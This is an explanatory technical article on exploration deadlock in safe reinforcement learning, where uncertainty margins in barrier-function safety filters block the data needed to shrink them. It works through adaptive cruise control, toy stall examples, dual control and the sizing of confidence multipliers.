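# Exploration deadlock in safe reinforcement learning: when uncertainty margins block the data that would shrink them

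## What is a barrier margin, and how can it stop an agent from learning?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. An agent observes the state of a system, applies an input, receives a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. On a physical machine, a bad trial can break something or hurt someone, and safe reinforcement learning aims to prevent that while the agent is still learning. One common approach places a small program between the agent and the machine. The program uses a model of the machine to check whether each input is safe, and corrects the input if it is not. When the model is itself still learning from data, the check has to include a margin for the model's errors. Exploration deadlock occurs when this margin rules out the measurements that would reduce it, so the range of things the agent may do stops growing.

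### A car behind another car

Adaptive cruise control is a standard example in this literature. In the version in *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a car with a target speed of 24 metres per second follows another driving at a constant 14. It must stay back by at least the distance it travels in 1.8 seconds. The controller is uncertain about the car's mass and rolling resistance. It is therefore also uncertain how quickly the car will brake, because the same force slows a heavy car less than a light one.

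The state x consists of the car's speed v and the gap z. The input u is the force at the wheels, positive for throttle and negative for braking. The system has the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where f describes what happens with no input and g describes how strongly the input acts. For the car, with mass m and rolling resistance F(v), the speed changes at the rate (u − F(v))/m and the gap at the rate 14 − v.

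A function h of the state marks out the safe set: the system is safe where h(x) is at least 0. Here h(x) = z − 1.8v, the number of metres to spare. Safety over time means that a car which starts in this set never leaves it, a property that control theorists call forward invariance. In the 1940s Nagumo showed that a condition on the edge of the set is enough, namely that h must not be falling where h = 0. That leaves open what a controller should do further in. Some later methods required that h never fall anywhere, which is far too strict: a car 200 metres behind could never close up. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, proposed the weaker requirement that the field now uses:

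dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

The function α is strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. If α(h) = h/2, a car with 20 metres to spare may lose them at up to 10 metres per second, a car with 5 metres to spare at up to 2.5, and a car with no metres to spare may not lose any. If there is always a permitted input that satisfies this condition, h is a control barrier function (CBF). *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) also gives a converse: under mild conditions on the set, if any controller can keep the system inside it, then h is a CBF. So with a perfect model, the condition imposes few unnecessary restrictions.

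### The safety filter

For the car, the rate of change of h works out as

dh/dt = (14 − v) + 1.8F(v)/m − 1.8u/m

and the barrier condition becomes an upper limit on the wheel force. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, use a mass of 1,650 kilograms and a resistance of 0.2 + 10v + 0.5v² newtons. At 20 metres per second and a gap of 56 metres (h = 20), with α(h) = h/2, the limit is then about 4,070 newtons of throttle. At a gap of 41 metres (h = 5) the limit is negative, and the car must brake with at least 2,810 newtons.

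A safety filter applies this limit to the inputs the learning agent proposes. At each step, it solves a small optimisation problem to find the input closest to the proposed one that satisfies the barrier condition. At the 56-metre gap, a proposal of 3,000 newtons passes unchanged, and a proposal of 6,000 is reduced to 4,070. The filter does not depend on how the agent chose its proposal, so it can be added to any learning algorithm. In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) describe their algorithm as the first to combine barrier-based controllers with model-free reinforcement learning, which learns a policy without planning through a model.

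The filter is feasible when at least one permitted input satisfies the condition. Brakes have a maximum force, so sometimes no permitted input does, and the optimisation problem has no solution. To avoid this, Cheng and colleagues add a slack variable, a heavily penalised allowance for breaking the condition. The solver then always returns an input, but when the slack is above zero, the system is guaranteed only to stay within a set somewhat larger than the safe one.

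### Learning the brakes

The numbers above hold only if the filter has the right mass and resistance. In practice it has a nominal model, such as the manufacturer's figures for an empty car, while the real car carries a load. The true rate of change of h is then the nominal rate plus an unknown error Δ(x, u). Castañeda and colleagues learn Δ directly because it is a single number for each state and input, which makes it easier to learn than the full dynamics. At every time step, the observed change in h minus the nominal model's predicted change gives a noisy measurement of Δ.

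The usual tool for learning such an error is a Gaussian process (GP), a regression method that returns a predicted value at every point and a standard deviation to go with it. It rests on a kernel k(p, q), a function that expresses how similar the unknown values at two points p and q should be. Given N measurements, collected in a column y, the prediction μ and the variance σ² at a new point q are

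μ(q) = k(q)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(q) = k(q, q) − k(q)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(q)

K is the N-by-N table of kernel values between the measured points, k(q) is the column of kernel values between q and each measured point, s² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The first formula is a weighted sum of past measurements, with more weight on points similar to q. The second starts with k(q, q), the uncertainty before any data, and subtracts the uncertainty that the measurements remove.

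The measured values y do not appear in the second formula. With the kernel fixed, uncertainty at a point depends only on where the agent has taken measurements, and distant measurements barely lower it, however good their results. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 before any data, and the noise has standard deviation 0.3. With the common squared exponential kernel, one measurement lowers the standard deviation to 0.3 at the measured point. It is still 2.4 at a distance of one length scale, the kernel's unit of similarity, and 3.0 at three length scales.

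For the car, a "point" is a state together with an input. If the agent has only held a steady throttle at some speed, its data determine the combined effect of f and g at that throttle, but not how the effect changes when u turns negative. Cheng and colleagues and *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt, 2017) avoid this difficulty by assuming that the unknown part of the dynamics depends only on the state and that the effect of the input is known. A measurement at a given state is then equally useful whatever the input was. That assumption is reasonable for a drone in an unfamiliar wind, but not for a car with untested brakes, because the effect of the input is what the agent needs to learn.

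### The tightened condition

Write r(x, u) for the predicted rate of change of h, that is, the nominal rate plus the GP's prediction μ(x, u). The filter now enforces

r(x, u) − βσ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The right-hand side is the same as before. On the left, σ(x, u) is the model's standard deviation at this state and input, and β (beta) is a multiplier that depends on the confidence the designer demands and on assumptions about how irregular the unknown error can be. The uncertainty margin is βσ. The left-hand side is the pessimistic estimate, the lowest rate of change of h that is consistent with the data. Adding βσ instead of subtracting it gives the optimistic estimate. The certified set contains the states that the agent can prove safe from its current data. Many schemes need a small certified set, or a controller already known to be safe, to start from.

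A guarantee built on this condition holds "with probability 1 − δ". In the version of Castañeda and colleagues, this means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the prediction error stays within βσ simultaneously for every state, every input and any number of measurements. A car checks the condition at thousands of points in a single drive, so a guarantee for the whole drive needs a bound that holds at all of them at once. Cheng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues quote a probability of about 95% for a multiplier of two, which applies to a Gaussian error at one point. Both papers then attach the same probability to safety across the whole set, which does not follow from the pointwise figure alone. At 95% per point, the error would exceed the bound in fifty of a thousand independent checks on average.

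Even the stronger statement holds only if the unknown error belongs to the class of functions that the kernel can represent, its size has a known limit, and h is a control barrier function for the real car as well as for the nominal one. The bound shows that an input is safe only if the input passes the tightened condition, so where no input passes, it identifies no safe input.

### The circle

Suppose the margin is 3 metres per second whatever the input, and the GP's prediction is exactly right. At 20 metres per second and a gap of 56 metres, the throttle limit drops from 4,070 newtons to about 1,320. With a margin of 5, the car has to brake, although with a perfect model it could still accelerate hard. The margin also increases the final gap. As h falls towards 6, α(h) = h/2 falls towards 3 and the margin cancels it, so the filter stops the car from closing in any further. The follower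 settles 31.2 metres behind the other car, although 25.2 would be safe.

From there it collects no measurements at shorter gaps. With little data, the standard deviation is large, and so is the margin. The filter then allows few states and inputs, which yield little new data, so the margin stays large.

Deadlock can arise from untried inputs as well as unvisited states. A car that follows smoothly at 14 metres per second holds an almost constant throttle and hardly touches the brakes, so the uncertainty about hard braking does not shrink. Castañeda and colleagues make the general point that when all the data near a state come from a controller pursuing performance, uncertainty stays high for other inputs, possibly including the one that safety will later require. States in which only hard braking would keep the car safe then remain uncertified, so the car avoids them.

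Not every margin leads to deadlock. Wang and colleagues rely on the margin's dependence on σ to expand the certified region, since each measurement lowers σ and more states then satisfy the condition. Measurements at a gap of 31 metres also reduce the uncertainty at 30 metres, so the margin there shrinks a little and the car can move closer. Deadlock occurs when this expansion stops short of what the true system would allow. Whether that happens depends on the kernel, the noise and β.

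Researchers still regard the restriction as an open problem. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) warns that filtering with barrier functions "can severely restrict exploration", especially when the safe set is small or modelling bounds make it conservative. It says methods for enlarging the safe set during exploration are less developed for barrier functions than for Lyapunov functions, which are energy-like functions used to prove stability.

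### Stalled learning, lost reward and unsafe states

An exploration deadlock is a stall in learning in which the certified set, or the set of allowed inputs, stops growing although the true system would permit more. It does not always reduce the reward. If the reward depends only on speed, the car earns as much at 31.2 metres as it would at 25.2, because it drives at 14 metres per second in both places. If the reward also falls with the amount of road the car takes up, the six extra metres lower it for as long as the stall lasts.

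Reward can also fall when learning has not stalled. A large margin early in training slows the car down even if the margin is shrinking on schedule, and even with a perfect model the car can't reach its target of 24 metres per second while following another doing 14. Low reward is therefore poor evidence of deadlock. Better evidence would be a standard deviation that has stopped falling just outside the certified set, or at inputs the filter keeps rejecting.

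A deadlocked agent may never come near a safety violation, which is a state with h below 0. A car that keeps too much distance is, if anything, safer than it needs to be. The danger comes when conditions change faster than the agent's data. Suppose the car has only driven on open road at a steady throttle and then comes up on slow traffic. It has to brake, but the model is least certain about braking, and the margin may be so large that no braking force satisfies the tightened condition. The filter is then infeasible when the car needs it. Some of the literature, including the 2025 review, calls this infeasibility "deadlock", but it is different from a deadlock in learning. A filter can stay feasible indefinitely after learning has stopped, and it can briefly become infeasible while the agent is learning well.

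## When exactly does learning stop?

The certified set can stop growing for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy. In a boundary stall, no measurement the agent is allowed to take would let it certify a state outside the set. In an input stall, the agent has too little data on how its inputs affect the system to show that any of them would keep it safe. In a reward stall, a permitted measurement would enlarge the set, but the agent's objective doesn't favor taking it because the reward there is low.

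### The boundary stall: four states in a row

Suppose four states lie in a row, one unit apart. Each has a safety value, and a state is safe if its value is at least 0. For an agent behind a safety filter, the value could be the room left in the barrier condition, dh/dt + α(h), under the most protective input. The true values are 1.0, 0.65, 0.7 and 0.9, so all four states are safe, but at the start the agent knows only that the first one is. It may visit a state only after certifying it as safe, and each visit gives a reading of that state's value with an error of at most 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every reading happens to equal the true value.

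To conclude anything about a state it has not visited, the agent needs an assumption about how fast the value can change. A Lipschitz constant L is such an assumption: between neighbouring states, the value changes by at most L. The neighbour's value is then at least

reading − error − L

and the agent certifies the neighbour if this number is 0 or more. The table gives the number for each step along the row.

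| L | Error | From state 1 to 2 | From state 2 to 3 | From state 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.30 | −0.05 | not reached |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.20 | −0.15 | not reached |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.05 | not reached |

With L = 0.5 the agent reaches the end of the row, taking one reading at each state. With L = 0.6, one reading per state leaves it stuck at the second state. If the errors of separate readings are independent, averaging four readings there halves the error to 0.05, and the third state then narrowly passes the safety check. With a Gaussian process, the error bound βσ shrinks somewhat more slowly than the error of the average does, because β grows with the number of measurements, but repeated readings at one state still drive the bound towards zero.

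With L = 0.7, repeating the measurements doesn't help. Even a perfect reading of 0.65 at the second state guarantees a value of only −0.05 at the third. The assumption is correct but loose, since the steepest true change between neighbours is 0.35. Given that assumption, the agent is right to stop. A row with the values 1.0, 0.65 and −0.05 also obeys L = 0.7 and would produce exactly the same readings at the first two states, so the agent cannot rule out that the third state is unsafe. The high values at the third and fourth states make no difference, because the agent must first get past the second state, where the value is lowest, and 0.65 is less than L.

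The spacing between states matters as much as L does. If the agent could stop halfway between the second and third states, it would need to allow for a change of only 0.35. The halfway state would have a guaranteed value of 0.65 − 0.1 − 0.35 = 0.20, so the agent could visit it, take a reading there, and go on to the third state. With arbitrarily small steps, it would get stuck only where the safety value drops to about the size of the measurement error. The stall is therefore permanent only if the steps have a minimum size. That minimum may come from a machine that cannot hold intermediate states, or from the algorithm, since many methods in this area divide a continuous space into a grid.

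*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) defines the limit of this process in general terms. An agent searches for the best parameters, such as the gains of a robot's controller, and every trial must satisfy a safety constraint that the agent does not know in advance. If the agent knows the constraint's value at its starting point to within a precision ε, it can infer that some other points are safe too. It then learns the value at all of those points to within ε, which lets it certify further points, and it repeats this indefinitely. The largest reachable safe set is the set of all points certified this way. In the row of four states with L = 0.6, this set contains two states at a precision of 0.1 and all four at 0.05. With L = 0.7, it contains two states at any precision.

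Bottero and colleagues take the best point inside the reachable set as the goal, because in general an agent cannot find the best safe point overall without ever trying an unsafe one. That is a fair way to judge an algorithm, but the reachable set depends on the agent's assumptions and can be much smaller than the system allows. An agent that assumes L = 0.7 and stops at the second state is in a deadlock, yet it has explored its whole reachable set, which is all that a convergence proof guarantees.

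SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, uses a Lipschitz constant L in this way, and Bottero and colleagues object that L is hard to set in practice. Their own method certifies a point when the GP's pessimistic estimate there is at least 0, and it keeps every point it has certified, so the certified set never shrinks. The method still assumes smoothness, but through the kernel instead of L. With a squared exponential kernel, a prior mean of 0, a prior standard deviation of 1 and β = 2, a single exact reading of 1.0 certifies points up to 0.47 length scales away, while a reading of 0.65 certifies points up to 0.32 length scales away. A length scale that is too short therefore reduces how far the agent can explore, just as an L that is too large does.

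### The input stall: no push that surely helps

Now take a single safety measure h that changes at the rate

dh/dt = −0.1 + g u

Left alone, h falls by 0.1 per second. The input u can raise it, but the agent is unsure of the gain g, which is the effect of one unit of input. Its estimate of g is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.6. With β = 2 and α(h) = h, the tightened barrier condition is

−0.1 + u − 1.2|u| ≥ −h

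The agent's confidence interval for g runs from −0.2 to 2.2, so it can't rule out that pushing in the direction that probably helps would do harm. For a positive input u, the left-hand side of the condition is −0.1 − 0.2u, so pushing harder lowers the guaranteed rate. For a negative input, it is −0.1 − 2.2|u|, which is even lower for a push of the same size. The best guarantee comes from doing nothing, which satisfies the condition only while h is at least 0.1. Below that, the filter is infeasible, even though an input of 0.1 would hold h steady if g really is 1.

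Suppose the agent starts at h = 1 and its reward penalizes input energy but does not depend on h. Its learning policy therefore proposes u = 0, and the filter allows this for nine seconds. Even hundreds of measurements of dh/dt during this time would give no information about g, because g is multiplied by zero and each measurement is −0.1 plus noise. After nine seconds, h reaches 0.1 and the filter has no solution. If the input stays at zero, the system leaves the safe set one second later.

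A single probe early on would have prevented this. At h = 1, suppose the agent applies u = 1 for a tenth of a second and measures the rate of change as 0.9, with a noise standard deviation of 0.3. That reading points to a gain of 1.0, which agrees with the estimate, and it makes the estimate much more precise. The variance of g falls from 0.36 to

1 / (1/0.36 + 1/0.09) = 0.072

which is a standard deviation of 0.27. The lowest plausible gain is now 1 − 2 × 0.27 = 0.46. Even at h = 0, where the condition does not let h fall at all, the agent can certify any input of about 0.22 or more, since 0.46 × 0.22 cancels the downward drift of 0.1.

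The probe risked only a small drop in h. In the worst case within the confidence bounds, g was −0.2 and h fell at 0.3 per second, or by 0.03 over the tenth of a second the probe lasted. Doing nothing for the same time would have lowered h by 0.01. On the agent's best estimate, the probe would raise h by 0.09.

After the probe, the estimated gain exceeds β times its own standard deviation. The estimated gain is still 1, but β times its standard deviation has fallen from 1.2 to 0.54. A stronger push improves the guarantee only when the estimated gain is the larger of the two. Castañeda and colleagues use a matrix version of this comparison for systems with several inputs.

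The number of probes needed also depends on their size, because information about g grows with the square of the input. If the readings match the estimate, one probe of slightly more than 0.33 is enough to change the result of the comparison, but with probes of 0.1 the agent needs twelve. If the agent's uncertainty about g is realistic, a single probe of u = 1 gives a reading too low to change the result roughly one time in five, and the agent has to probe again.

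### Why the filter alone does not cause it

At h = 1, the filter in this example permits any input between −0.41 and 4.5, a range that easily includes the probe u = 1. The agent did not take the probe because its learning policy did not call for it. The input stall therefore starts with the data, as it does for the car that barely brakes.

Learning can also stall when the agent uses large inputs all the time. Suppose the drift is also unknown, so that dh/dt = a + g u, where a and g are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.6. If the reward-seeking controller always applies u = 2, the agent eventually learns the rate of change at u = 2 almost exactly, but the standard deviation of the rate at u = −2 falls only from 1.34 to 1.07. If negative inputs are the protective ones, the agent has learned almost nothing it can use in an emergency. Where the rewarding input is also the protective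 one, ordinary operation supplies the right data and this stall does not arise.

Castañeda and colleagues show the problem in a cruise-control simulation. Their car starts at 20 metres per second, 100 metres behind a slower one, with no previous data. In one run, it takes measurements at regular intervals, but only of the inputs its controller chooses to reach its target speed. Once the following distance starts to matter, the safety filter becomes infeasible and the car ends up closer than the safe distance. In another run, the car also taps the brakes whenever it knows too little about the effect of braking. It stays safe throughout, but the taps slow it down when it has no other reason to brake. When the researchers supply informative data beforehand, the car stays safe without any taps. Because the simulation covers only one car with one input, it shows that regular measurement can be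 insufficient but not how often this happens on real machines.

Feasibility is a poor warning sign here. In the invented example, the filter stays feasible for all nine seconds, even though the agent has no input that it knows to be protective. Castañeda and colleagues also describe this situation, in which the barrier condition holds only because the system needs no help yet, and the system may later drift to a state where it does. Comparing the estimated gain with βσ gives a better warning, and the agent can do this while h is still large.

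The agent has to act on the warning early, because the filter permits a smaller range of inputs as h falls over time. The range is −0.18 to 2 at h = 0.5 and −0.05 to 0.5 at h = 0.2, and only zero is allowed at h = 0.1. The filter rules out a probe of u = 1 below h = 0.3, and below about 0.17 it also rules out the smallest probe that could settle the matter on its own. So the agent's policy leaves the gain unmeasured at first, and later the filter prevents the measurement. By then, relaxing the filter would mean taking a real risk, whereas a probe in the first seven seconds would have satisfied the filter without any change to it.

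### The reward stall: nothing to gain next door

In the four-state example with L = 0.5, one reading per state is enough to certify the whole row. Suppose the designer gives the agent the reward per visit for each state: 1.0 at the first, 0.5 at the second and third, and 3.0 at the fourth. The agent has certified the first two states. If it always picks the certified state with the highest reward, it stays at the first forever. It never measures the safety value at the second state, so it never certifies the third and never reaches the fourth.

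The detour would have been worthwhile. Visiting the second and third states once each loses 0.5 reward per visit, but the fourth state then yields 2.0 more than the first on every visit. The uncertainty margins do not prevent this detour. The agent skips it because its decision rule compares only certified states and ignores whether a measurement at one of them could allow others to be certified.

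Optimism, the usual cure for too little exploration in reinforcement learning, does not fix this. An optimistic agent favours options whose reward is uncertain because they might turn out well, but here the agent knows the rewards and only safety is uncertain. It would go straight to the fourth state if the safety constraint allowed it, and the states on the way there are unattractive. Bottero and colleagues therefore argue that a safe learner must also explore areas that are unlikely to contain the optimum, if measurements there reveal which other points are safe. Algorithms for expanding the certified set deliberately take such measurements, at states called expanders.

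A simple experiment separates this stall from a boundary stall. The agent ignores reward for a while and measures whatever it is least sure of inside the certified set. If the set starts growing again, the pursuit of reward was the obstacle. If the set does not grow even after repeated measurements, the obstacle is the assumptions, the measurement precision or the spacing of the states.

### Dual control and the turn-off phenomenon

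Control engineers ran into the conflict between acting and learning long before anyone used barrier functions with learning agents. Feldbaum (1960) introduced dual control in *Dual control theory. I*. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, explain what he meant by the dual effect. An input has a dual effect if it changes both the system's state and how well the controller can estimate the system. In the example above, u = 1 has a dual effect on the gain, and u = 0 does not.

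Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Control*, works through the simplest case. An output y should stay near zero, and at each step it changes by bu plus noise, where b is an unknown gain. If the controller knew b, it would apply u = −y/b and cancel the error in one step. It could simply insert its estimate b̂ instead, as if the estimate were exact, which engineers call certainty equivalence. Or it could allow for the chance that the estimate is wrong. Writing p for the variance of the estimate, the expected squared output at the next step is

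(y + b̂u)² + pu² + noise variance

The middle term penalises large inputs in proportion to the uncertainty. Minimising the whole expression over u gives the cautious controller:

u = −(y/b̂) × b̂²/(b̂² + p)

This is the certainty-equivalent input scaled down by the factor b̂²/(b̂² + p), which is close to 1 when the estimate is precise and close to 0 when p is large compared with b̂².

This kind of caution can reinforce itself. With b̂ = 0.05, p = 0.36 and an output error of 1, certainty equivalence would apply an input of −20, which is reckless with so poor an estimate. The cautious controller applies −0.14. With a noise standard deviation of 0.3, the next measurement lowers p only from 0.36 to about 0.335. If the true gain also drifts, adding 0.03 to the variance at each step, p ends up at 0.365, slightly higher than before. Unless the output error has grown, the next input is then even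 smaller. As this repeats, the control action fades away and the controller stops learning about b.

This is the turn-off phenomenon, a name that goes back at least to Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971), a report from the Lund Institute of Technology. In *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a lecture course at the Technical University of Denmark, Ritschel (2026) notes that turn-off usually occurs when the gain or the control signal is small. He concludes that the cautious controller suits systems whose parameters are constant or nearly so, but not general time-varying systems. He calls any learning it does "accidental", a by-product of inputs applied for other reasons.

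Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated a two-step problem in which the controller must keep a state near zero while a constant disturbance pushes it away. In one of their seven test cases, the expected gain is 0 with a variance of 0.5, so the controller doesn't know which direction of input helps. Four of the five algorithms they compared chose a first input of zero, learned nothing from it, and ended with an average cost of 24.10. The fifth, which accounts for the value of future information, chose a first input of 2.40 and reduced the cost to 18.70. It probed too hard, since the best first input was 1.67, with a cost of 17.60, according to a search with 10,000 simulated runs for each value.

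In the other six cases, the probing algorithm never had the lowest cost of the five. The expected gain was not zero, so all the algorithms applied some input and learned about the gain without deliberate probing. Bar-Shalom and Tse also point to the short horizon, which leaves only one step to use what the first step reveals. Deliberate probing helped in their tests only where ordinary control would have revealed nothing.

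In principle, the remedy is to plan further ahead. A controller that minimises its cost over many steps will accept a loss now to gain information it can use later, and it probes exactly as much as that information is worth. Åström simulated such a controller on a system whose gain varied tenfold and changed sign halfway through, and it had little difficulty. But finding the optimal policy means solving a problem over every possible state of knowledge as well as every state of the system. Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, calls this computationally intractable and says that many practical approximations add active probing to a cautious controller. Ritschel lists several: setting a minimum size for the input, limiting how large the variance may become, adding a term for uncertainty to the cost, or adding a test signal on top of the control.

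### What carries over to a safety filter

The basic mechanism is the same. Uncertainty about how the system responds keeps the input small, and an input too small to affect the system is also too small to reveal its response. The remedies are also similar to the old ones. The simulated car brakes whenever uncertainty about its brakes gets too large, which amounts to limiting the variance and adding a test signal.

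The older cautious controller, however, trades uncertainty off against performance, so its input shrinks gradually and reaches zero only if the estimated gain does. A filter enforces the barrier condition as a hard constraint and has a cut-off. With β = 2, a stronger push stops improving the guarantee once the estimated gain falls to twice its standard deviation, a point at which the cautious controller would still apply 80% of its full input. In the input-stall example, with an estimate of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the cautious controller would apply 74% of its full input at any value of h, while the filter cannot certify a protective input of any size when h is below 0.1.

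The cautious controller and the agent behind a safety filter also respond in opposite ways as things get worse. The cautious controller's input is proportional to the error, so a growing error tends to end a turn-off by itself. In the turn-off example, if the output error grows from 1 to 10, the input grows from −0.14 to −1.4, and a single measurement then cuts the variance from 0.36 to about 0.04. Behind a safety filter, the range of permitted inputs shrinks as h falls, so the agent has the least freedom to learn when it most needs the information. A dual controller can postpone a probe and perform somewhat worse because of the delay, but an agent with a barrier condition may lose the chance to probe altogether.

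A dual controller can accept an experiment with a bad worst case if the expected benefit is large enough, but a filtered agent can run a probe only if it would remain safe in the worst case within its confidence bounds, however unlikely that case is and however valuable the information would be. In the input-stall example, the worst-case loss of 0.03 was acceptable only because h was 1.

This is also why planning ahead, the classical remedy, helps with only some stalls. It can end a reward stall, since an agent that looks a few steps ahead will see that two low-reward visits lead to a high-reward state. It can prevent an input stall if the agent probes while h is still high. It does not help an agent that assumes L = 0.7 and is in the second of four safe states, because the agent could not determine whether the third state is safe from any measurement it is allowed to take.

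## Is the margin larger than it has to be?

An agent stuck behind a large margin may lack data, or its designer may have used a formula that gives a larger β than the data and assumptions require. The designer can check for the second cause by recomputing β with a tighter formula, keeping the same data and assumptions. If the agent can then move again, the original formula was causing the deadlock.

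### What goes into β

The most important of the four quantities in the standard formulas for β is B, an assumed upper limit on the size of the unknown function. Size here means the function's RKHS (reproducing kernel Hilbert space) norm, which depends on the kernel. The norm grows with the function's height, and much faster if the function changes sharply within one length scale. For example, suppose the kernel is squared exponential with a prior standard deviation of 1, and two points are half a length scale apart. A function that equals 1 at both points can have a norm as low as 1.03, but one that equals 1 at one point and −1 at the other has a norm of at least 4.1. With this kernel, a function of norm B also never exceeds B anywhere.

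R describes the measurement noise, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The maximum information gain γ is the most that N measurements could reveal about the function, which is the largest possible value of ½ ln det(I + K/s²). With a noise variance s² of 0.01, a single measurement has an information gain of 2.3. If 50 measurements have a total gain of 10, they overlap so much that they reveal about as much as four or five unrelated ones.

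### Three margins from the same data

Suppose B = 2, the noise level is 0.1, γ = 10, N = 50 and δ = 0.01, with one unknown function to learn. Castañeda and colleagues use a formula that goes back to a 2010 theorem by Srinivas and colleagues:

β = √(2B² + 300 γ ln³((N + 1)/δ))

The logarithm of 5,100 is 8.54 and its cube is 622, so β is about 1,370. The B term under the square root is 8, and the other term is almost 1.9 million.

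For a single output, the formula that Capone and colleagues use is

β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

which gives 2 + 0.1 × 5.59, or about 2.6.

The noise assumptions do not explain the gap. The older theorem requires noise with a fixed maximum size, but Castañeda and colleagues describe their measurement noise as Gaussian, which has no maximum. The newer formula requires only sub-Gaussian noise, which means that large errors are at least as rare as under a Gaussian. Noise that never exceeds 0.1 meets this condition with R = 0.1, so the newer formula covers more cases and still gives a far smaller β. The large term in the older formula is not multiplied by the noise level, so a more precise sensor does not reduce it.

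However, the figure of 2.6 comes with a condition. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, explain that the newer formula holds when the Gaussian process assumes a noise variance of at least 1, whatever the real noise is. Capone and colleagues fit theirs with the real variance, which here would be 0.01. For assumed variances s² below 1, Fiedler and colleagues give a version that a program can compute from the data:

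β = B + (R/s) √(ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ))

With s = 0.1 and a log determinant of at most 2γ = 20, β is at most 7.4.

A larger β can produce a smaller margin because the assumed variance also affects σ. The table shows the margin at an isolated point that the agent has measured once, with a prior standard deviation of 1. Every row uses γ = 10 for simplicity, although γ would be lower with an assumed variance of 1.

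| Formula | Assumed noise variance | β | σ after one measurement | Margin βσ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.01 | 1,370 | 0.10 | 136 |
| Newer, under its stated condition | 1 | 2.6 | 0.71 | 1.8 |
| Newer, computed from the data | 0.01 | 7.4 | 0.10 | 0.74 |

Since B = 2, the function's value is between −2 and 2 everywhere, so a margin of 136 gives a looser bound than the agent has without any data. With the older formula, the agent would have to measure the same point about 24,000 times to bring the margin down to 2, even if γ stayed at 10. An agent stuck for this reason does not need to learn anything new about its system. Fiedler and colleagues point out more generally that the original bounds can prevent exploration entirely, even when the designer knows every quantity in them.

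In the tighter formula, β is more sensitive to B than to the failure probability δ. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises β only from 7.4 to 8.2, while doubling B instead raises it to 9.4.

Some slack remains even then, because β in these formulas includes all of B, no matter how much of the function the data already explain. For noise-free measurements, *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives a sharper bound that replaces B with √(B² − ‖s‖²), where ‖s‖ is the norm of the smoothest function through the data. If B is 2 and that function has a norm of 1.9, the multiplier falls from 2 to 0.62. The margin then depends on the measured values, although σ does not.

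### Setting β by hand

Researchers have usually chosen β themselves to avoid the oversized values the formulas give. Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants they know of does this, and they list published work with β fixed at 2, 3 and 4. An agent with β = 2 may explore well, but it has no safety guarantee.

To see how often β = 2 fails, they generated 100 random functions of norm 10, drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements from each, and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to every set. On average, the true function left the band of two standard deviations in 2,727 of the 10,000 sets. This count varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882. They drew the measurements from [0, 1] but checked the band on [−2, 2], which includes places far from any data. The band is widest there, but a function of norm 10 can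 still exceed it.

They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with β = 2 on one such function, with a safety threshold slightly below the function's average value. It tried an unsafe point in 28.6% of the runs, the worst result among the 100 functions in their summary. The average across those functions, 3.95%, is a fairer measure of typical behaviour, but a designer can't know in advance which kind of function the machine has.

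### Two repairs

Fiedler and colleagues propose two alternatives. One of them, Real-β-SafeOpt, keeps the original algorithm but computes β from the data with the tighter formula. It still needs a value for B.

Their other algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), stops using the Gaussian process for safety. It certifies a new point if

measurement − E − L × distance ≥ safety threshold

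where E is a limit on the noise and L is the Lipschitz constant. This is the rule from the example of four states in a row. If E and L are correct, the algorithm never tries an unsafe point, with no failure probability attached. The Gaussian process only helps choose where to measure, so a designer can set β freely without affecting safety.

The researchers compared these algorithms on the 100 functions of norm 10, with 10,000 runs per function. Final performance is the value of the best point found, as a share of the distance from the safety threshold to the function's maximum.

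| Method | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

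With the correct B and a modern formula, almost a third of the runs never started exploring. LoSBO got almost all of them exploring without a violation, so the functions themselves did not cause most of these failures.

The settings of the paper's main comparison suggest why. The noise there never exceeds 0.01, so a single measurement gives the function's value at that point to within 0.01. Real-β-SafeOpt assumes a noise variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1. After one measurement, σ is 0.1 and β is about 10.4, so the margin is roughly 1.0. LoSBO subtracts 0.02, twice the noise limit. The doubling is meant to avoid false alarms, since a safe point close to the threshold can give a measurement below it.

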